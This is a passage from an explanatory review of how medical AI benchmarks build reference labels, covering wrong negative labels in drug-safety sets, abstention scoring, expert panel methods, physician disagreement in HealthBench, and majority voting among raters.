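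Stricter rules can remove some of the most likely mistakes. Drugs in the same class often share side effects, so a harm listed on one drug's label may just not have been added to a related drug's label yet. *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators* therefore accepts a negative only if the harm is missing from the labels of every drug in the class. *A plea to stop using the case‐control design in retrospective database studies* describes checking the most widely used drugs first, because a harm is more likely to have been discovered if many people have taken the drug.

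The same difficulty arises when the label concerns one patient's prescription. *MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used Anthropic's Claude to write 5,001 invented cases from the warnings in two drug references. A prescription is "Safe" only if it triggers none of 17 kinds of risk, such as an allergy, an interaction or poor kidney function. About half of the safe cases contain something that looks dangerous but is not, which makes them a good test for false alarms. Five medical students labeled 507 cases before seeing the benchmark's answers, and agreement on the verdict was almost perfect. This is good evidence that the labels follow from the documented warnings. But "Safe" means only that no documented warning applies, so a model that recognized a harm missing from both references would be marked as raising a false alarm.

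### Wrong negatives and the score of a perfect system

In 2016 three drug-safety researchers, one of them a Pfizer employee, searched the literature for links that OMOP had missed. They counted 233 negative pairs, though other descriptions of the set list 234. Of the 233, 21 did not meet OMOP's own criteria, and another 19 had case reports, case series or observational evidence of a link. That made 40 negatives (17%) wrong or possibly wrong.

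Part of the problem was OMOP's inconsistent rule for case reports. When case reports were the only evidence linking a drug to a harm, OMOP labeled the pair positive if a particular textbook on drug-induced diseases cited them and negative if it did not. Two drugs with equally good evidence could therefore get opposite labels. This matters most for liver injury and heart attack, where most of OMOP's positive labels rest on case reports alone.

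If all 40 doubtful pairs are harmful and every other label is right, a perfect system would answer yes to the 165 positive pairs and the 40 mislabeled ones, and no to the remaining 193.

| | If all 40 are wrong | If only the 19 with published evidence are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers marked wrong | 40 | 19 |
| Specificity of a perfect system | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Accuracy of a perfect system | 89.9% | 95.2% |

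A system that reproduced OMOP's mistakes would score 100% in both columns and appear better than the perfect one. The true number of wrong negatives could be lower than 19, because a case report may attribute a harm to the wrong drug. It could also be higher than 40, because a literature search cannot find unpublished harms.

Researchers now use these labels to test language models. In *Probing Large Language Model Hidden States for Adverse Drug Reaction Knowledge*, Berkowitz, Weissenbacher and colleagues (2025) gave drug names to Gemma 2, an older Google model, recorded its internal activity, and trained a simple classifier to predict OMOP's labels from that activity. The classifier's AUC was 0.902 for liver injury and between 0.954 and 0.963 for the other three harms. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive pair above a random negative one, counting ties as half.

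A perfect system that gave every harmful pair the same high score would have an AUC of about 0.91 if all 40 doubtful negatives were wrong, or 0.96 if only 19 were. If the errors are spread evenly across the four harms, the 0.91 figure applies to each harm, and the classifier exceeded it on three. One explanation is that most of the 40 negatives are right. Another is that the classifier, which trained on the labels of OMOP's compilers, learned which pairs they tended to call positive. The scores alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

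Low scores are just as hard to interpret. Kontsioti and colleagues tested three established methods of detecting drug interactions against their own reference set and got AUCs between 0.42 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. These scores may be due to poor methods or to poor labels.

An evaluator can check negative labels against data that played no part in choosing them. If the labels are right, the drugs' apparent effects on those events should average about zero. *Empirical-Null Calibration Challenges Comparative CNS Safety Signals for Androgen-Receptor Pathway Inhibitors* reports such a check on four prostate cancer drugs. The negative controls were 12 common complaints, including nausea, rash and hot flushes, and their average effect was above zero for three of the drugs. Five of the 12 turned out to be established effects of these drugs or of blocking male hormones. The replacement set contains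 18 events with no plausible mechanism, such as cataracts and tooth decay. A researcher who chooses new controls after seeing the results could keep swapping them until the average looked right, but a written rule about mechanisms reduces that risk.

### An audit of missing evidence on liver injury

When a search finds little, the evaluator can label the question "not enough evidence" instead of "no harm". That label can also be wrong, because the evidence may exist where the evaluator did not look. Shi and colleagues ran into this problem when they audited whether language models hold back from judging a drug's liver risk when direct evidence is missing.

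The 47 drugs were chosen as a stress test, so the results do not estimate how models perform on medicines in general. Twenty-two were older drugs with labels from the FDA's lists, 12 positive and 10 negative. The other 25 were recent or little known. LiverTox's categories supplied positive labels for 2 and negative labels for 8, and the other 15 were unresolved.

Five models rated each drug three times from memory and three times using a packet of PubMed titles and abstracts, for a total of 1,410 responses. Each response had to include a risk score from 0 to 100, a risk category and a confidence score, and to state whether the model was abstaining. To keep the labels hidden, Shi and colleagues removed any article that mentioned LiverTox or the FDA's lists. The packets contained direct evidence about liver injury for 9 drugs and none for the other 38.

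| Model | Abstained from memory, 38 drugs without direct evidence | Chose a definite risk category from the packet, 9 drugs with direct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 33.3% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.1% | 96.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.8% | 96.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.8% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 5.3% | 25.9% |

With the packet, every model abstained on all 38 drugs without direct evidence, but the prompt gave the number of direct records and told the model to abstain or answer "uncertain" if that number was zero. The 100% figure shows that the models followed an instruction, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, but doesn't establish whether they would have recognized the lack of direct evidence themselves.

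A smaller experiment with DeepSeek and Qwen comes closer to testing that. When the prompt supplied the articles without grading them as direct or indirect evidence, the models still abstained substantially more often. They could apparently detect, at least sometimes, that the articles did not answer the question.

The low abstention rates from memory are also ambiguous. The models used their existing knowledge, as instructed, and had not seen the packet. A model that had learned about a drug from its product label or a full article could reasonably give an answer even though the packet was empty. The confident low-risk answers that all five models gave about drugs on the FDA's positive list are a clearer warning sign. Only one such answer remained when the models had the packet.

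Qwen's results show why an evaluator should measure both kinds of error. Qwen abstained less often than the other models when answering from memory, yet it usually answered "uncertain" when given direct evidence. A test that counted only abstentions on unanswerable questions would have missed the second problem.

### Checking the audit's own labels

Shi and colleagues searched PubMed again to see what their packets had missed. They examined 78 candidate articles by hand and found direct evidence for five more drugs. The original search had therefore captured only 9 of the 14 drugs with such evidence, or 64%. As a statement about the literature, the "no direct evidence" label was wrong for at least 5 of 38 drugs. For those five, models received credit for abstaining on a question that published research addressed. The second search also covered only titles and abstracts, so it may have missed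 others.

Four of the five drugs were on the FDA's positive list. The fifth was the negative control primaquine, so its "no harm" and "no direct evidence" labels were both doubtful.

In the other check, the expert review, both reviewers accepted the risk category in all or nearly all of the 24 low-risk answers. At least some of those answers contradicted a positive label. A positive label and a low-risk answer can both be right if the drug injures livers, but very rarely. An evaluator who marks every such answer as false reassurance will overstate the danger.

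The reviewers disagreed much more about warnings. They saw six answers that rated a drug as high risk or seemed to warn too strongly. One reviewer thought only one of these went too far, and the other thought all six did. Six hand-picked answers cannot show how often experts disagree, but they suggest that false alarms need a clearer definition than "rated a negative control as high risk". Both reviewers approved all 15 abstentions they saw.

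The labels for the newer drugs have another weakness, because the audit counted LiverTox category D (one to three published cases) as negative along with category E. A new drug with three published cases therefore gets the same label as an old drug that millions have taken without apparent harm.

This grouping did limited damage in the audit because only a high-risk answer counted as a false alarm, so a model could rate a category D drug as moderate risk without penalty. In a yes-or-no test with the same grouping, a model would be marked wrong for agreeing with the published cases, so category D drugs belong with the unresolved drugs.

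### Scoring questions that have no settled answer

The evaluator still has to decide how to score a model on an unresolved question. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, of which 60 have reliable labels and 40 are unresolved. One model answers all 100 questions with complete confidence and gets 48 of the 60 labeled questions right. A second answers 50 of the 60 with 90% confidence and gets 45 right. It abstains on the other 10 and on 30 of the 40 unresolved questions. A third always abstains. If abstaining counts as giving a probability of 50%, the models rank as follows under the three common scoring methods.

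| Model | Drop unresolved questions | Reward abstention on them | Score stated probabilities (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 80% | 48% | 0.20 |
| Sometimes abstains | 75% | 75% | 0.12 |
| Always abstains | 0% | 40% | 0.25 |

Dropping the unresolved questions is the simplest method. OMOP and EU-ADR leave out unresolved pairs, and NeuroClaimBench does not score its unresolved claims. But if abstaining on a labeled question counts as an error and answering an unresolved one is not penalized, a model always scores best by answering. Developers who train or select models for this score will encourage guessing. The score also covers only the questions with the best evidence, which are probably the easiest.

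Rewarding abstention removes the incentive to guess, but it can reward a model for never answering. In the liver audit, a program that abstained on every drug would have matched the evidence packet for 38 of 47 drugs (81%) without reading anything. The evaluator therefore also has to penalize unnecessary abstention. Shi and colleagues did this in a side analysis of the answers their experts had reviewed, assigning separate values to correct answers, appropriate abstentions, false reassurance, excessive warnings and unnecessary abstentions.

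The penalty for a wrong answer determines how confident a model should be before it answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *k* points and an abstention earns nothing. A model with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) if it answers, so it should answer only if *p* is above *k* / (*k* + 1). That threshold is 50% if *k* is 1 and 90% if *k* is 9. The evaluator should state the penalty in the prompt so that the model can adjust to it. Even then, a mistaken "unresolved" label will penalize a model for using articles that the first PubMed search missed.

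The remaining option is to ask for a probability instead of a yes, a no or an abstention. The last column of the table uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the actual outcome, counted as 1 or 0. If a drug has a 30% chance of being harmful, the expected penalty is 0.21 for an answer of 30%, 0.25 for 50% and 0.30 for 0%. A model therefore scores best by stating the probability that the evidence supports.

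This method also gives no immediate score for unresolved questions, but the evaluator can store the model's probabilities and score them when better evidence appears. Since the model cannot predict which questions will eventually get labels, it has no incentive to overstate its confidence on any of them. Treating 50% as the correct answer in the meantime would be a mistake, because an unstudied drug does not have an even chance of causing any given harm.

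However, waiting for evidence brings back the imbalance between the two kinds of label. Regulators announce when they add a harm to a drug's label, but nobody announces that another year has passed without one. If the evaluator scores only questions settled by these announcements, nearly all the reference labels will be "harmful", and models that gave every possible harm a high probability will look best. To prevent this, the evaluator can set a review date and a minimum number of closely followed users in advance. A drug that reaches both without a case then counts as negative for harm at rates above 3/*n*.

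## Labels made by expert panels

When the published evidence does not settle a question, an evaluator can ask specialists to answer it. An expert panel is two or more specialists who produce a label by vote, discussion or adjudication, in which a further expert or a structured discussion settles a disagreement. Medical researchers used panels long before language models existed, because many diseases have no single test that proves the diagnosis. A panel can weigh a patient's whole history, as a doctor would, but the quality of its label depends on its members and how they reached their answer.

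Studies that rely on an expert panel's diagnosis often don't explain how the panel reached it. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, reviewed 81 such studies. Thirty concerned psychiatric disorders, 17 heart and circulatory disease, and ten lung disease. Sixty-seven (83%) left out information needed to repeat the procedure. Only 29 (36%) explained how the panel handled disagreements, and only 17 (21%) gave a figure for agreement. Many used the term "consensus diagnosis" without making clear whether the members had talked until they agreed or the term just meant that there was a panel.

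Reporting did not improve over the period the review covers, which ends in May 2012. *The LEADING guideline* has since set reporting standards for expert panels, because the established guidelines for medical studies do not fully cover them.

### Who sits on the panel and what they see

Most panels are small. Of the 63 studies that reported panel size, 29 used two members, 18 used three, and none used more than nine. Bertens and colleagues think these numbers are low, since researchers convene panels because the diagnosis is difficult.

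Extra panel members help only if they make different mistakes. If three specialists are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority will be right about 90% of the time. If they all learned the same mistaken rule in training, they will all repeat the mistake, and their agreement will make the label look more reliable than it is.

Mixing specialties reduces this risk, but it can bring in people with less experience of the question. *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, includes gynaecologists, cancer specialists, fertility nurses and orthopaedic surgeons on its panel. A nurse may know more than a surgeon about fertility treatment but less about a tumour, so the evaluator needs to match panel members to questions as well as list their credentials.

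The next choice is what to show the panel. Nearly all the panels in the 2013 review worked from written summaries, and only nine studies also supplied original material such as X-ray images. If a summary omits a second drug the patient was taking, every panel member will miss it.

About a quarter of the studies also told the panel what happened to the patient later. *Symptom checkers* recommends this for judging apps that people consult about their symptoms. A panel would wait for a set period, then decide what had been wrong with each person and what the app should have advised. Knowing the outcome improves a label for the diagnosis, but it can make a label for the advice unfair. Suppose a model advises rest for a headache that looks harmless, and the patient turns out to have a brain tumour. The advice may have been reasonable given the information available, so a panel judging advice should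 not know the outcome.

### Answering before seeing the model's answer

A panel that sees the result of the test under study may give it too much weight. The test then looks more accurate than it is, which researchers call incorporation bias. The same thing can happen with a language model if the panel reads the model's answer before giving its own. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which is called anchoring. Suppose the evidence in 100 cases supports two diagnoses equally, and a panel working alone would choose the model's diagnosis in 50 of them. If seeing the model's answer raises that to 70, 20 more of its answers are marked correct even though the answers haven't changed.

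The obvious remedy is to have experts answer first. For *WHBench*, four to six experts answered each question without seeing one another's responses. Their answers averaged 94 words, while models typically wrote 200 to 500, so it would be difficult to hide which was which from anyone who later compares them.

Withholding a model's answer can also deprive the panel of useful information, since the answer may include something the experts overlooked. Two of the studies in the 2013 review handled the equivalent problem with staged unblinding, in which the panel made a diagnosis without the test result, then looked at the result and made another. An evaluator can do the same with a model's answer and keep both labels. If the panel changes its mind, a new expert can examine the evidence without knowing which answer came first.

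Sometimes the evaluator wants experts to rate the model's answer itself, as the two reviewers did in the liver study by Shi and colleagues. Such ratings tend to produce a higher score than grading against answers experts wrote beforehand, because experts usually accept more answers than they would give themselves.

### Judging alone and settling differences

Members who discuss a case before writing anything down can influence one another. If the most senior person speaks first and the others defer, the panel will record a unanimous label that rests on one opinion. Having members judge each case alone first guards against this and shows how much they disagreed before the discussion. In the 2013 review, members judged alone first in 24 studies and met as a group from the start in 11. The other 46 studies did not report which approach they used.

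There are several ways to turn separate judgments into a label, and each can introduce its own errors.

| Method | What the members do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | Answer separately, and the most common answer wins | The majority shares a mistake, and the minority's reasons disappear |
| Discussion | Talk until they agree | Junior members defer, or people give way to end the meeting |
| Adjudication | Pass disagreements to a further expert | The hardest labels rest on one person |
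| Delphi | Answer anonymously in several rounds, seeing a summary of the group's answers between rounds | Members drift towards the middle without any new evidence |
| RAND/UCLA | Rate options alone, discuss them, then rate them alone again | Discussion can still sway the second ratings |

Adjudicators are often senior to the people they overrule. In *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, two raters with training in mental health or clinical psychology scored answers to people at risk of suicide, and a "third senior reviewer" settled their differences. The researchers sensibly calculated agreement before this step, since the adjudicated scores would not have shown the raters' disagreement.

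In the Delphi method, panel members don't know who gave which answer, so seniority counts for less and they can change their minds without losing face. But they can still conform to the group. If seven of nine members choose one answer in the first round and all nine choose it in the third, the evaluator should check whether the two who switched gave a reason for doing so.

RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles developed the RAND/UCLA method to judge whether medical procedures are appropriate. Usually, a panel of about nine experts rates each procedure from 1 to 9 according to whether its expected benefits outweigh its harms. The members then meet, review the spread of ratings, discuss their differences and rate again. A median of 7 to 9 means "appropriate" and 1 to 3 means "inappropriate", provided the members do not disagree too much. Any other result means "uncertain". Because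 the panel does not have to reach consensus, the method is well suited to sparse evidence, where an evaluator needs a way to leave a label unresolved.

*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical safety benchmark, uses a modified version of the RAND/UCLA scale that also reflects the severity of harm from taking a wrong action or omitting a right one. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions in 100 cases, giving 12,747 ratings, or three per action. Under a common rule for panels of nine, there is disagreement when at least three members rate an option at each end of the scale. Three raters can never meet that rule, so a panel this small needs a different definition of disagreement.

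Evaluators can save experts' time by sending them only the disputed cases. *Diagnostic accuracy of evaluation of suspected syncope in the emergency department* describes such a system for patients who had fainted. If the treating doctor's diagnosis, a research doctor's diagnosis and the diagnosis after a year of follow-up all matched, the researchers accepted that diagnosis as correct. Three outside specialists reviewed the remaining cases and met in person only for those they could not agree on. Under this system, the specialists never see cases where all three initial diagnoses are wrong in the same way. Sending them a random sample of the undisputed cases would show how often this happens.

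### Two unanimous panels

Two recent studies of language models both used unanimous panels, but one unanimous label is much easier to trust than the other.

Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, filmed three interviews in which a trained actor played a patient with depression, mania or schizophrenia. Three senior psychiatrists rated 100 symptoms in each interview as absent, present or not assessable. They reviewed each video alone, then met and discussed it until they were unanimous. This took about three hours per video, for interviews that lasted 24 to 33 minutes.

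All three psychiatrists had contributed to the manual that defines the symptoms and had trained others to use it. They were well qualified to apply its definitions, but they probably also shared any habits of interpretation common among its contributors. Their label is best described as the rating the manual's own experts would give the interview.

The panel also had evidence that the models lacked, because it saw the video and the models read only transcripts. Nine of the 100 symptoms, such as motor restlessness, depend on watching the patient. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rated these "not assessable" in 17 of 27 instances. That is often a sensible answer from a transcript, but it may be wrong by the panel's labels. Without those nine symptoms, the model's accuracy on the schizophrenia interview rose from 60% to 66%. To test how well a model reads a transcript, the evaluator would need labels from a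 panel that had read only the transcript.

In *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-4o in Analyzing Oral Mucosal Lesions*, Vaira, Lechien and colleagues (2025) used a panel of five surgeons and ear, nose and throat specialists, each with more than 20 years of experience. The panel discussed 110 photographs of mouths, 100 showing lesions and 10 showing healthy tissue, until they agreed on the most likely diagnosis for each. The panel judged the same photographs as the model, which made the comparison fairer in that respect. But the researchers acknowledge that they could not measure disagreement, because the panel deliberated together from the start and no individual ratings were kept. The data therefore can't distinguish a diagnosis that all five recognized at once from one that three members persuaded the other two to accept.

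They also lacked biopsy results for some of the lesions. In two cases the panel diagnosed melanoma and the model diagnosed squamous cell carcinoma, another cancer. A biopsy could have settled which was right, but the study counts the panel as correct.

The model matched the panel on 85 of the 100 lesions. The panel reviewed the 15 mismatches and judged the model's diagnosis plausible in 10 of them, so the score would be 95% if any reasonable diagnosis counted. However, the panel was assessing alternatives to its own diagnoses, and experts not involved in the first decision might have judged them differently. The 85% also excludes the healthy mouths, where the model reported a lesion in seven of ten.

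### Why physicians disagree about HealthBench answers

HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, provides much more data on expert disagreement. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote its criteria for grading answers in health conversations. One part of the benchmark uses 34 standard criteria that several physicians had validated, such as whether an answer tells someone with an emergency to get help.

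In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments that 186 of these physicians made using the standard criteria. Each case consists of a conversation, a model's answer and one criterion, which physicians mark as met or not met. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases.

Borgohain and Mariathas used a statistical model to divide the variation in these marks among its sources.

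| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Which physician judged | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Which criterion applied | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Unexplained | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physician's share is small because few physicians were consistently strict or lenient. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Two physicians who pass the same number of answers can still pass different ones, so physicians aren't necessarily interchangeable.

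The 81.8% in the table is the unexplained share of variation in the marks, not of disagreement. Marks also vary because some answers are better than others, and the statistical model has no term for the individual case, so the unexplained share includes those real differences.

For yes-or-no marks, the variance among physicians judging the same case is half their disagreement rate, or about 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so differences between cases account for about 0.07. The criteria explain 0.03 of that. By this rough calculation, the remaining 0.04 is more than a quarter of the "unexplained" variance, and it probably reflects real differences in how well the answers met the criteria.

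Borgohain and Mariathas also looked directly for causes of disagreement, and most of the candidates explained little. The choice of criterion accounted for 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, depending on the method. No two medical specialties differed reliably. A program that used features such as answer length predicted disagreement only slightly better than chance.

Missing information made more difference. Physicians had already classified some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained.

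| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds that physicians disagreed were 2.55 times as high for cases with missing context or ambiguous phrasing as for cases with no uncertainty. In a separate comparison of context alone, physicians disagreed on 35.3% of cases without enough context and 25.8% of those with enough, an odds ratio of 1.56. An evaluator can therefore reduce some disagreement with little effort by adding the patient's age, dose or other medicines to the question. Most disagreement would remain, because these categories explained only 3.4% of its variation.

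Genuine medical ambiguity made almost no difference to how often physicians agreed, but HealthBench's criteria for uncertain questions largely concern how an answer handles the uncertainty. Two physicians can agree that an answer expresses doubt while disagreeing about whether a drug caused a rare reaction. The result is encouraging for labels about how a model communicates, but it is weak evidence about whether a panel would agree on the medical facts when evidence is sparse.

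### What two raters cannot show

In 94.1% of the HealthBench cases, exactly two physicians gave a judgment, so there is no majority when they disagree. Even when they agree, a third physician might have disagreed.

With only two raters per case, an evaluator also cannot tell whether disagreement is spread across all cases or concentrated in some. If 87% of physicians would give one mark on every case and 13% would give the other, two randomly chosen raters would disagree on about 22.5% of cases. The rate would be about the same if all physicians agreed on 55% of cases and split evenly on the other 45%. Adding raters and taking the majority works in the first situation, but in the second, nearly half the cases have no majority among physicians, so any majority among the raters would be due to chance.

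Five raters per case would show whether disagreement is spread thinly across cases or concentrated in some of them. Three-to-two splits would occur in about 13% of cases if it were spread thinly and in about 28% if it were concentrated. The evaluator would need five raters only for a random sample of cases.

No physician judged the same case twice, so some of the apparent disagreement between physicians may come from individual physicians being inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite an earlier study in which pathologists reread breast biopsies. For atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancerous, the pathologists repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. An evaluator can measure this inconsistency by mixing a few repeated cases into each rater's work some weeks later.

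### Psychiatrists rating answers about suicide

Experts can also disagree because they want different things from an answer. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 answers from four language models to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then rated the answers alone, without knowing which model had written each one. They scored eight qualities, including empathy and the likelihood of harm, from 1 to 5.

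Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from differences between the answers rather than from the raters or chance. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities, and researchers usually regard anything below 0.40 as poor. Ratings differed from the group's mean by an average of 0.602 points on answers that might reinforce hallucinations, 0.598 on answers that might support suicidal thoughts, and 0.566 on self-harm. Disagreement was lowest, at 0.461, on answers about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The abstract lists suicide and self-harm as the most disputed subjects, although the figure for hallucinations is slightly higher.

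Like kappa, the intraclass correlation can be low because most answers deserve similar scores, but some of the psychiatrists' differences were large. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for respecting the limits of what an AI system should do, while another averaged 3.8. Interviews showed that the stricter psychiatrist gave high marks only when an answer reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, while the more lenient one was satisfied if an answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

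Jafari and colleagues conclude that adjudication would not help because it would force one psychiatrist to abandon a defensible view, and that averaging the scores would produce a standard nobody holds. They also point out that guidelines for treating patients over months do not transfer easily to judging a single reply. They recommend that experts state their approach in advance and that evaluators keep the ratings from each approach separate.

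They are right that an average can hide a disagreement about values. But the evaluator could remove much of this dispute by replacing the scale with two questions, whether the answer says it comes from an AI and whether it suggests professional help. The psychiatrists would probably agree on both. The evaluator would still have to decide how much each question should count, but readers could see that decision and change it.

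The study's harm ratings are also hard to interpret because Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as the best score on every scale, but later treat the strict psychiatrist's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 as signs of severe and likely harm. If 5 was the best score, this psychiatrist thought the answers were the least harmful.

Clinicians can agree much better when they have more specific instructions. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had six clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, some of whom were suicidal. Three of the six rated each conversation independently on five aspects of safety, using a form with 30 defined items. Agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. All three clinicians gave the same rating in 336 of 450 instances, two of the three agreed in 113, and all three differed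 in one.

The clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company behind the benchmark, and received training and feedback on the form, so part of their agreement may reflect shared rating habits. Each group of three included one psychologist, who dissented in only 7 of the 113 split decisions. If each member had been equally likely to dissent, the psychologist would have done so in about 38. The clinicians rated separately, so deference in a meeting cannot explain this, but the others may have learned to read the form as the psychologists did. A second group of clinicians from outside the company could help check this.

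Agreement can be higher still on a narrow question. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, graders decided whether a chatbot had answered a question directly, not whether the answer was safe. They agreed on 292 of 300 responses, with a kappa of 0.92. Evaluators can often increase agreement by asking an easier question, but they need to check that the easier question is still the one they care about.

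### Guidelines instead of opinion

Some critics want benchmarks to rely less on panels. Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, argue that HealthBench may treat regional habits and individual physicians' quirks as correct answers. They think the risk is greatest for poorer countries, because local guidelines may differ from what the physicians are used to and the benchmark has few questions on neglected tropical diseases. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, similarly notes that HealthBench does not cover guidelines specific to China. HealthBench's physicians come from 60 countries, but this variety does little to protect a label that depends on two physicians.

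Mutisya and colleagues propose linking each criterion to a dated version of a clinical guideline and giving more weight to recommendations with better evidence, as rated by GRADE. Special rules would cover cases that the guideline does not fit. Anyone could then trace a label to its evidence and update it when the guideline changes. A physician's opinion can be traced this way only if the physician writes down the reasons.

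The main objection is that guidelines often don't cover rare cases. A criterion for a patient like those in OGCaReBench, for example, would have no guideline to link to. Weighting by evidence would also make questions about rare harms count least towards the score, even where a wrong answer could kill someone, because their GRADE ratings are usually low. The rules for exceptions would help only if somebody decided when a patient was an exception, which again requires expert judgment.

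Panels also write guidelines. *Developing guidelines in low-income and middle-income countries* (English, Irimu and colleagues, 2017) describes how Kenya developed guidance on hospital care over four rounds between 2005 and 2015, using evidence reviews and consensus procedures. The researchers knew of few other sustained national programmes in Sub-Saharan Africa. In many of the places that most concern Mutisya and colleagues, an evaluator may therefore have to use a foreign guideline, which could bring back the regional mismatch.

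Still, a guideline panel that works from a systematic review and publishes its reasoning is a better source than two physicians' opinions. The evaluator should use a guideline when it directly answers the question for the right kind of patient, and an expert panel when no guideline does. The two sets of scores should be reported separately, because a model could do well on common conditions with clear guidance and badly on rare ones.

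### When qualified experts fail the answer key

Sometimes one group of experts writes the answer key and another group scores badly against it. The score alone does not show whether the questions are hard or the key is wrong.

GPQA, a set of difficult science questions from 2023, is an early example. Experts with or pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% when the researchers discounted mistakes that the experts recognized after seeing the official answer. The increase suggests that the key was right on some hard questions, but experts may also accept a confident explanation too readily. The researchers also released a smaller "Diamond" set, chosen mainly because both experts who tried each question had agreed with the key. Leading models have since scored above 90% on it. Unless the models had seen the answers or shared the question writers' mistakes, at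 most about a tenth of that key can be wrong.

The Virology Capabilities Test, from 2025, poses practical laboratory problems. Virologists scored well below 50%, even on questions in their own specialties. Practical knowledge often passes from person to person without reaching a textbook, so low scores are plausible even if the answer key is right. For the same reason, outsiders have few published sources to check the key against.

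When experts disagree with the answer key, the spread of their answers can help an evaluator tell a hard or unclear question from a possible error in the key. Suppose ten experts answer a four-option question and three match the key. If the other seven are scattered across the remaining options, the question is probably hard or unclear. If all seven choose the same option, they either share a misconception or are right, and the evaluator needs to check the key.

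The study by Lenz and colleagues has enough raters to look for such patterns. Besides testing models, they had 108 clinicians rate the filmed interviews, and the clinicians matched the panel's key on 68% of symptoms on average. The task was probably hard for the clinicians, since most were still in training and they had only the length of the video plus 15 minutes, while the panel took three hours.

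But mistakes by individual clinicians cannot explain the whole gap. Taking the clinicians' most common rating should cancel out most such mistakes, yet that rating still differed from the panel's key on 69 of 300 items (23%). On 44 of those 69, the panel chose "not assessable" while the clinicians most often chose "absent" or "present". The clinicians may have read too much into the interviews, as Lenz and colleagues suggest, or the panel may have used a stricter standard for "not assessable" than psychiatrists use in practice.

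Clinicians with more seniority did not clearly agree with the panel. When two clinicians disagreed on an item, a board-certified colleague matched the key between 59% and 68% of the time, depending on the video, though only three to nine such colleagues rated each video. To check the key, the evaluator could start with the 30 items that GPT-5.1 and more than 70% of the clinicians got wrong. Senior psychiatrists who had no part in writing the manual could answer these items, with three hours per video and without seeing the key. If they reach the panel's answers, the items are hard. If they agree with the clinicians, the evaluator should correct the key or mark those labels as unresolved.

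## Combining raters and sources that disagree

When raters or sources disagree, the evaluator needs a rule for turning their answers into one label. The simplest rule is a majority vote, but how much it helps depends on whether the raters make the same mistakes.

### Majority vote

Suppose three raters each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.8³ = 0.512. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, because any of the three could be the wrong one. The majority is right in both cases, so its accuracy is 0.512 + 0.384, or 89.6%.

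If the three raters always err together, their majority is right on 80% of questions, no better than a single rater. Yet they are unanimous on every question, while independent raters would be unanimous on only 52%.

Most panels fall between these extremes. If *k* raters have an average correlation of *φ* between their errors, the panel is worth about this many independent votes:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

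Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how many independent votes nine language models from seven developers were worth. The models answered 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another, and each label was the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation between models was 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority answer was right 72% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% predicted for independent raters. All nine gave the same answer to 319 questions, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. Models from different developers were only slightly less correlated (about 0.39) than models from the same developer (about 0.44).

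Some of the models' "errors" may be defensible, because the questions came from a collection chosen for how often people disagree about them. This explains little of the result, since the panel was still worth only 2.7 independent votes on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on a separate test with fixed answers. The models are no longer current, and the correlation among newer models or human specialists may differ.

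An evaluator without an answer key can see how often raters agree, but not how often they are wrong together. In *EVIDIAL*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculated that five automated raters were worth about 1.4 independent ones because their answers were so similar. But five accurate raters working independently would also give similar answers. To measure shared errors, the evaluator needs trustworthy answers to at least a sample of the questions.

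### Estimating each rater's error rates

A majority vote counts a careless rater as much as a careful one. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published an algorithm that estimates each rater's reliability without an answer key. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the algorithm when raters label the same items but have different systematic biases. If raters are judging whether each drug in a set is harmful, the algorithm works as follows.

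1. Give each drug a provisional probability of being harmful, such as the share of raters who voted yes.
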